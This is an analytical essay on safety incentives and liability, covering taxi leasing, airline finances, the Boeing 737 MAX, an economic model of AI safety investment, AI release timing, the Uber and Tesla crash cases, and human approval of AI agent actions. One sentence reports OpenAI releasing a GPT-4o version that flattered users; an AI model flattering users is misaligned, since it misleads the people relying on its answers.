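Taxi drivers who leased their cabs had good financial reasons to take less care. Jackson and Schneider (2010) report in *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?* that the owner paid $7,000 to $13,000 a year for insurance, $4,000 to $10,000 for maintenance and repairs, and about $28,000 to replace the car. The leasing driver paid a flat fee and bought the fuel, but kept every fare. The city capped a long-term lessee's deposit at $500, less than 2% of the price of a new cab. A driver who cut across traffic to reach a passenger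 therefore kept the fare, while the owner paid for most of the damage from any crash.

Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, compared all the city's long-term lessees with its owner-drivers. Moral hazard explained a "sizable fraction" of the lessees' accidents, driving violations and failed vehicle inspections. Because people who buy a cab may already be more careful, Schneider also compared drivers before and after they switched from leasing to owning.

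That nearly isolates the effect of ownership. But someone who buys a taxi may be settling down in other ways at the same time, and has had more practice by then. Lessees may also have collected more violations partly because they spent more hours on the road, since they didn't pay for wear on the car. Those extra violations would still result from separating driving from ownership, but through longer hours rather than more reckless driving.

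Jackson and Schneider then asked whether personal ties could replace ownership. Most of the lessees they studied shared a cab with an owner who drove the other shift, and 44% leased from someone born in the same country. Their main outcome measure was the number of summonses for breaking taxi rules, because accidents were too rare to give precise estimates.

In a simple comparison, drivers averaged 0.09 fewer summonses every six months when they and the owner came from the same country. Among 58 drivers who switched between owners from their own country and other owners, the difference was 0.334, according to Jackson and Schneider's revised version. A third method, based on how close drivers happened to live to an owner from their own country, gave 0.251. The published paper, Jackson and Schneider (2011), describes the improvement as almost half a standard deviation.

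The gap between 0.09 and the larger estimates suggests that owners accepted less able drivers from their own community because they could count on them to try harder. The benefit grew with the number of the owner's compatriots living near the owner, and hardly depended on how many lived near the driver. This pattern fits a community that can make life unpleasant for someone who wrecks a neighbour's cab, and affection doesn't seem to be the reason for the extra effort.

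The results cover only fifty-eight drivers, and a summons for a missing trip record is much less serious than a crash. The direction of the results is still believable because it closely matches the incentives. The largest effects were for the kinds of summons that brought the owner a fine.

Hired drivers can be relatively safe. Schaller Consulting's *NYC Cabbies Less Crash-Prone Than Other Drivers* reported that the city's taxis and hired cars crashed a third less often per mile than other vehicles in 2004. Taxis had 4.6 reported crashes per million miles, but each cab covered about 175 miles a day, so at that rate it would crash about once every three and a half years.

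A robotaxi company that owns and insures its cars is in the same position as an owner-driver, except that it isn't riding in the car. The leasing problem returns when one party makes the driving decisions and another pays for the damage. A Cybercab buyer pays for the insurance while Tesla's software drives, so Tesla's position is much like a lessee's. A neighbour's disapproval won't influence the software, so the owner has to rely on the law, the insurer's right to recover its money, or Tesla's concern for future sales.

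### Airlines with thin profits

Airlines show what happens to safety when a fleet operator is short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself cause losses. Rose also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the improvement in safety over time.

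An airline operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident every four million departures. The estimate was less than two standard errors from zero, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The stronger evidence came from comparing each airline's more and less profitable years, which gave a larger and more precise estimate of the effect. The same airline had more accidents after its less profitable years. Good management could make some airlines both more profitable and safer than others, but it can't explain this pattern unless the airline's management also changed.

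Among smaller airlines, the same change in margin went with roughly 16% to 21% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data alone weren't enough to establish that size made a difference, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 were, although airlines differ in how honestly they report those. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. A company near bankruptcy also has less to lose from an accident because, like any other judgment-proof injurer, it couldn't pay the full damages.

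Later researchers have mostly also found a link. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents in a sample of 110 airlines from 26 countries between 1990 and 2009. In *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, Stamolampros found that accidents and incidents at American airlines were also associated with conditions no single airline controls, such as fuel prices and interest rates.

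Rose couldn't observe what airlines spent on safety, only the later outcomes. In *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) treated safety spending as the link between an airline's finances and its accidents. They also allowed for accidents affecting spending, since an airline may spend more on safety after a crash.

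One study suggests that the link between financial performance and safety isn't simple. BYU, the American university where the researcher Peter Madsen works, reports that his study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found them safest when they were doing much better or much worse than their recent results. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal, and became 7% less likely for every 10% that its performance differed from that goal in either direction.

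That makes sense if managers cut safety to reach a financial target. A company $2 million short of its yearly target can reach it by postponing some maintenance, but a company $200 million short can't, and one that has already passed its target doesn't need to. Madsen doubts that anyone makes this trade consciously.

Rose and Madsen can both be right, since Rose measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its own goal. But an inspector using Rose's results would focus on small airlines that are losing money, while one using Madsen's would focus on any airline that is on course to only just meet its goal.

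### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the taxi and airline studies, the operator cut its own safety margins. With the 737 MAX, fleet buyers pressured Boeing, which cut safety margins without telling them what it had cut.

In 2011, American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new fuel-efficient jets. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to be able to fly the new version without simulator training. If a simulator session costs $2,000 per pilot, an airline with 9,000 pilots would pay $18 million and have to take each pilot off the schedule for the session.

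Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so that promise alone put $150 million at stake, and other customers also wanted to avoid the training.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system because calling it new might lead to more training. Boeing later gave the software more power and let it act at lower speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training requirements group about that change. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

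The FAA accepted a short computer course, and the manuals for American airlines didn't mention MCAS. An alert was meant to warn crews when two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but didn't tell airlines until after the first crash. Also in 2017, the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Boeing persuaded it not to go ahead.

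Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The airlines had the expertise and bargaining power that are supposed to protect large commercial buyers, but used that power to ask for less training. This was reasonable given what they knew, since experienced 737 pilots would have learned little from practising on an aircraft that behaved like the old one. Bargaining power improves safety only when the buyer knows what it is giving up. The passengers knew even less, and most had chosen an airline and a departure time, not an aircraft.

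Boeing's saving looks absurd in hindsight because the groundings that followed cost it about $20 billion, more than 130 times the $150 million it had at stake with Southwest. But a manager in 2013 had to weigh a certain cost against an unlikely disaster. On those two figures alone, avoiding the training made financial sense as long as the chance of such a disaster was below 0.75%. Boeing was mistaken partly because it didn't know how dangerous its own system was, and the effort to avoid training discouraged people from finding out.

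### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Cloud-hosted AI has a similar chain, in which a developer supplies many competing businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much each would spend on safety if all of them cared only about profit. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified advice.

The model has one developer, at least two competing deployers, and customers who buy more when prices fall. The companies act in this order:

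1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own version.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Only the deployers pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. For each unit sold, the cost of accidents is:

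b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the developer uses, k is the number a deployer adds, and b reflects how costly accidents are. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer are as useful as 100 of the agency's. If β is also 0.5, quadrupling the combined total of useful examples, counted in the agency's terms, halves the cost of accidents.

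#### Why competing deployers spend more

Each deployer has a target for total training and adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 400 and the developer's work is worth 100, the deployer adds 300.

Competition raises that target. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can lower its price and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because they only moved from one company to another. With ten agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each has four times as much to gain from safety as the industry does. Each agency's target is then 400 examples, about 2.5 times the roughly 160 that would maximise the industry's total profit.

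Safety spending above what the industry would like isn't necessarily too high. A traveller who caught malaria would probably not think the agency had overspent, but Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. It counts profits and what customers get from the product.

#### Why the developer may spend too little

The developer's training helps every deployer, but the developer receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose a training example costs the developer $1 and each of the ten agencies $40, and the developer can negotiate fees equal to half of what its work is worth to them.

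If the developer went from 10,000 examples to 40,000, it would spend another $30,000. Its work would then be worth 200 examples to each agency instead of 100, saving each agency $4,000 and all ten $40,000. The developer and the agencies together would be $10,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but because each negotiates alone, the developer could raise its fees by only $20,000 in total, so it stays at 10,000 examples.

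In the economic model, charging by the amount of text, as developers usually do for business access, further weakens the developer's incentive to improve safety. Deployers use the product less, so the developer gains less from making it safer than it would if it charged a flat subscription plus the cost of running the AI.

#### What fines and minimum standards change

Larger fines raise the deployers' targets. With the same numbers, doubling the cost of an accident would raise each agency's target from 400 to about 635 and reduce accidents by about a fifth. Tsoy reports that making the developer liable instead leads to similar results, because the fees adjust. That requires both sides to be able to bargain, which a small agency can't do if it has to accept standard terms, including a cap on what the developer owes it.

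A minimum standard for the developer may improve safety less than a regulator would expect.

| Developer's examples | Worth to each agency | Agency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no rule) | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 40,000 required | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 250,000 required | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The middle rule saves the industry money but makes the chatbots no safer, because the agencies cut their own work by the same amount. Only a rule that exceeds the agencies' own target reduces accidents. A minimum for the finished chatbot is more direct, since any standard above 400 raises the total. If either rule is too strict, deployers may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

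Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard lowers the total safety training behind a deployer's chatbot, when the developer's examples are weighted by their value to that deployer. In a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could backfire, but that model had only one deployer and treated bargaining differently. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely heavily on either result.

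The model is also limited by its assumptions that all deployers are alike, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that safety training never makes an AI model less useful. It covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. A developer deciding whether its AI model could help someone build a weapon faces a different problem, because no deployer would lose customers over that risk until it was too late.

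The model also leaves out timing, so nobody in it gains by releasing a product a month before a competitor. The incentive to release first is probably the strongest pressure on AI developers today.

### Release dates at AI developers

If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, another month of testing delays $300 million in revenue. Customers can see the model's abilities on the first day, but not how thoroughly the developer tested it. Competition therefore rewards early release more reliably than careful testing, even if it makes deployers more careful with their own chatbots.

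The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had six months, while some testers of the newer o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may well be true, but one GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts.

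Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. Google had labelled the first release experimental, but the label probably meant little to users.

Developers' safety policies also take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve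 little if less careful rivals carried on.

If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers, the world may be no safer. This argument has some force, but every developer can make it, even if none of them thinks the resulting risk is acceptable. It therefore supports a rule that binds them all better than it supports each one relaxing its own safety margins.

Developers do sometimes delay a release for safety. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back after publishing them. Developers can correct a hosted model after release, which may encourage them to release it early.

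### What holds the pressure back

Reputation protects safety best when customers can see who was at fault and go elsewhere. A robotaxi passenger can switch apps after a crash but can't tell when an inspection has been skipped. Investors may not help much either. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found that airline shares moved sharply after accidents, which they attributed to short-term trading, but concluded that this didn't directly motivate airlines to become safer. A developer behind another company's chatbot has even less to fear, because users may never learn the developer's name.

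**Grounding** threatens a fleet much more than it threatens private owners, who can keep driving after somebody else's crash. If each of the 4,000 robotaxis earns $300 a day, a 60-day suspension costs the operator $72 million. The operator that gained $240,000 a year by dropping inspections would, on average, lose that gain if the cut raised its yearly chance of such a suspension by 1 in 300.

However, the threat of suspension works only if regulators are willing to carry it out. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Suspending a fleet becomes harder as more people depend on it, and fear of suspension also gives a company a reason to hide what happened, as Cruise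 did. Regulators have rarely suspended chatbots, although Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023.

Insurers could make cutting a safety precaution expensive immediately, before anyone gets hurt, but only if they check the precautions themselves. An insurer that looks only at past claims struggles as much as the operator to tell 21 crashes a year from 20, while one that can read the maintenance logs can raise the premium in the month the inspections stop. The largest fleets may escape this check by insuring themselves, and many insurers would rather exclude AI from their policies than inspect it.

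Regulators can remove the competitive reason for cutting inspections by requiring the same inspections of everyone. If every operator must keep its cars in the depot for an hour a month, none loses business to a rival that skips the inspection. Such minimum standards may partly explain why Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines. The standards work only if someone checks compliance, and checks are most useful when money is tight or a target is close. A regulator could ask robotaxi operators to report any cut in inspections or remote staff before it takes effect, and AI developers to report how many days their testers had with the final version of a model. This information is easy to collect without waiting for a crash.

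## What responsibility stays with owners, users and human supervisors

Users lose most safety decisions when a system moves into a fleet, but some precautions still depend on a choice only the user makes or a fact only the user knows. Companies also leave human supervisors formally in charge of systems that the supervisors have little chance of correcting. Blaming these supervisors does much less for safety than holding users responsible for the precautions that depend on them.

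### What users still have to do

A robotaxi passenger should wear a seat belt, and should look before opening the door onto a cycle lane whether or not the fleet operator has added a warning chime. Similarly, someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a scam email and then sends it is responsible for the fraud, even if the developer should have made the chatbot harder to trick.

Owners of private self-driving cars have to replace worn tyres, keep the sensors clean and install safety updates, unless the maker has taken over that work. Tesla's subscription for the Cybercab covers most of this work, but the owner still has to act on warning lights and report damage.

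With a chatbot, the user decides when to rely on an answer. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time. A wrong closing time for a restaurant would waste half an hour, so the expected loss is 18 seconds and a ten-minute check isn't worth making. Wrongly telling a traveller to Zambia that she doesn't need malaria tablets would cost her $250,000, so the expected loss is $2,500, which easily justifies a ten-minute call to a clinic.

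When a traveller asks a chatbot about malaria, only she knows whether she is planning a trip or settling a quiz question, so the developer can't decide for her whether to check the answer. But the developer may know how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong, and she doesn't. It is fairer to expect users to check answers when the developer tells them which kinds are unreliable. A general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them choose what to check.

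### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

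| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Hasn't yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still tracking her, without predicting her path | Looking down as the car leaves a curve, where an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
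| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Doesn't brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Starts to steer |

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

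The investigators found the street lighting sufficient, and a police officer driving the same car could see a person standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but a driver at normal speed would have needed far less distance. This evidence contradicts Marchant and Bazzi's claim in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that a human driver would probably not have seen Herzberg in time on an unlit road.

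Uber had also removed several protections that could have made up for an inattentive driver:

- It had turned off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.
- Its software couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and safety drivers had seen people do it.
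- It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, which let it run more cars.
- It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it knew about the problem.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision as contributing factors. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

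#### What happened to Vasquez and Uber

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies (Armstrong & Getty, *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case*, 2023).

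Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019), but it faced no criminal charges. A county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but didn't explain why.

Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. If so, Uber would deserve more of the blame. But investigators concluded that her personal phone was where she kept looking, and data from the car's tablet contradicted her earlier claim that she had been using the tablet.

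Convicting Vasquez was defensible, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. Holding only her criminally responsible is harder to justify, because Uber could change how all 254 of its safety drivers in Tempe worked and she could change only her own behaviour. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that warned drivers and their supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds. It could have taken most of these precautions before the crash.

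### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was an employee, George McGee owned the Tesla Model S that he crashed in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

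Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't warn McGee about them or use its emergency brakes. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control wouldn't brake while he was pressing the accelerator. McGee admitted he was responsible for driving safely, but he had thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

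Even an expert for the victims accepted that, in the final five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla had much more opportunity before that. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, about one every four days. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

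#### How the jury divided the money

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the total verdict at $329 million. Most reports give $243 million, which is the amount Tesla has to pay.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Victims' losses | About $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share | About $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
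| Total owed by Tesla | About $243 million |

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the losses was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with them, according to USA Today's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict*. Few motorists could pay $86 million, so when a jury assigns a driver more of the fault, the victims may receive less.

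The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla (2025) had argued that McGee, the driver, was the sole cause of the crash and that it had warned him extensively. On appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. The second point is weak because punitive damages punish a company for its own conduct, which can be reprehensible even when the driver is more at fault.

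Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the losses, the company would owe about $170 million in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

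Juries may not decide many similar cases. In September 2026, Tesla avoided a jury trial by settling a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

### Supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes

Drivers who use Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are still legally responsible, as McGee was, even though it handles city streets as well as highways. One Uber driver in San Francisco, Rohullah Hashimi, told a newspaper that by his own estimate he uses it about 95% of the time, TechSpot reported.

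Hashimi's score in Uber's app, which tracks things like braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98% when he used the software. The score measures how smoothly the car drives, not whether Hashimi would notice if the software missed a red light.

Better software can make this kind of supervision harder. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 95% of them. The car then crashes once every 200,000 miles. If an update cuts mistakes to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only half, the crash rate stays the same. These numbers are invented, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

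Tesla now uses a camera inside the car to check that drivers are watching the road, instead of relying on the steering wheel to detect their hands. This should catch more people looking at phones, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. Drivers can choose how aggressively the car behaves, with settings from "sloth" to "Mad Max". An owner who picks the most aggressive setting should bear some responsibility for that choice, and so should Tesla for offering it.

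### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame the human closest to an automated system's failure, even when that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

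One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, and the instrument they relied on gave a misleading reading. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error.

The response to the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. But Vasquez had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view, a working brake and enough time.

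*Benavides* fits less well, since the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and awarded punitive damages against it. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident, and this jury decided six years later, with detailed evidence about the car. But the imbalance doesn't always disappear with time. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than three years after the NTSB published its criticisms of Uber. Some of the mock jurors in the experiment on AI and fault also shifted blame from the AI system to its victim or user.

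#### The case for keeping users liable

The main objection to shielding users from liability is that they would become careless. If McGee had known that Tesla would pay for any crash, he would have had one less reason to leave his phone on the floor. Small-aircraft accidents fell after makers' liability expired, which supports this objection.

Drivers can also blame the software unfairly. In June 2026, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The driver said the car had been on Autopilot, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

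The two arguments conflict less if the law treats deliberate choices differently from lapses of attention. The threat of punishment can stop someone from starting a television show at the wheel, but it is much less effective at keeping anyone alert through hours in which nothing happens. If Vasquez had been watching the road but reacted a second too late, convicting her would have done little to prevent another crash, whereas putting a second person in the car might have prevented one.

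Users can also have a reason to take care when they bear only part of the loss. A driver who can pay at most $100,000 won't be more careful because the possible bill is $86 million instead of $1 million. Fines, a suspended licence or losing access to the software for a month could discourage phone use, while the developer pays for the predictable lapses that remain.

### Staff who watch many vehicles

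Suppose a remote employee watches video from 20 robotaxis, looking at each for three seconds in turn. The employee sees any one car for three seconds a minute, or 5% of the time. If a pedestrian steps out, leaving three seconds to react, the employee will probably be looking at another car. Calling the employee a supervisor therefore does little to protect the pedestrian, though it gives the company someone to blame.

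A car may stop at a junction and request confirmation from a remote employee that the way is clear. If the video plainly shows a cyclist and the employee approves the crossing without looking, the employee has been careless. But if a parked van hides the cyclist from the camera, or the video arrives two seconds late, whoever designed the process is at fault.

The operator also controls the pressure on its staff. An employee who takes 30 seconds over each request on a normal day may have ten cars waiting during a blackout. If managers praise fast answers and question slow ones, they share responsibility for a rushed approval. The employer would usually have to compensate the victim anyway, which leaves the question of whether the employee deserves dismissal or prosecution.

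### Employees who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as changing files or sending emails. Companies can require an employee to approve its actions first, but this may not make them safe.

Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day, a proper check of each takes two minutes, and the employee has an hour to review them all. That leaves 12 seconds per request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the employee will see one about every 33 working days, after approving thousands that were fine. The job resembles Vasquez's, except that the employee wouldn't have enough time even with perfect attention.

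Elish's concern applies strongly here, because the approval record will show that a person agreed to the harmful action. But an employee who approves a request labelled "permanently delete all customer records" without reading it has still made an avoidable mistake, and employees who are never held responsible may approve everything.

The company can reduce both problems by requiring approval only for actions that spend money, delete data or contact outsiders. That might cut the 300 requests to 15, which the employee could check in half an hour at two minutes each. The company would then have to limit what the agent can do without approval, and take responsibility for the other 285 actions.

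### What makes it fair to blame a supervisor

A supervisor needs enough time to prevent the harm, enough information to recognise it and the authority to stop it. The table applies these conditions to the people above.

| | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Two to four seconds to respond, enough if she was watching | Clear view of the road, but no timely warning from the software | Could brake or steer |
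| McGee | Clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 mph | General warnings, but none about the SUV | Full control of the car |
| Employee watching 20 cars | Sees each car for three seconds a minute | Whatever the cameras show | Depends on whether the employee can stop a car remotely |
| Employee approving 300 actions | 12 seconds each | Often a short summary | Can refuse, but may fall behind |

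Vasquez and McGee had what they needed to prevent their crashes, so blaming them is fair, though that doesn't excuse Uber or Tesla. The two employees, however, didn't have enough time, and more information or authority wouldn't have given them more.

Human supervisors need enough time to respond, even if they are ordinary people near the end of a shift. A company can test this by planting fake hazards among the real work, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If trained staff miss 40% of the fakes, one employee's failure to spot a real hazard isn't good evidence of carelessness. Britain applies the same idea to private drivers by requiring that a user-in-charge get enough time to take over.

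Anyone asked to approve an action has to be told the system's known weaknesses and the consequences of the action. "Run the clean-up script?" is not enough if the script will delete 40,000 records that have no backup.

Supervisors need to be free to use the authority they are given. An employee who is allowed to stop a robotaxi but loses a bonus for every unnecessary stop is not fully free to stop it. Staff also need to be able to say, without risking their jobs, that they have too many cars to watch.

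When one of these conditions is missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have provided it. For an employee, that is usually the fleet operator or another employer, and for a private driver it is usually the developer. The company should also have to prove that the conditions were met before it blames a supervisor, because it holds the staffing records, the video and the software logs.
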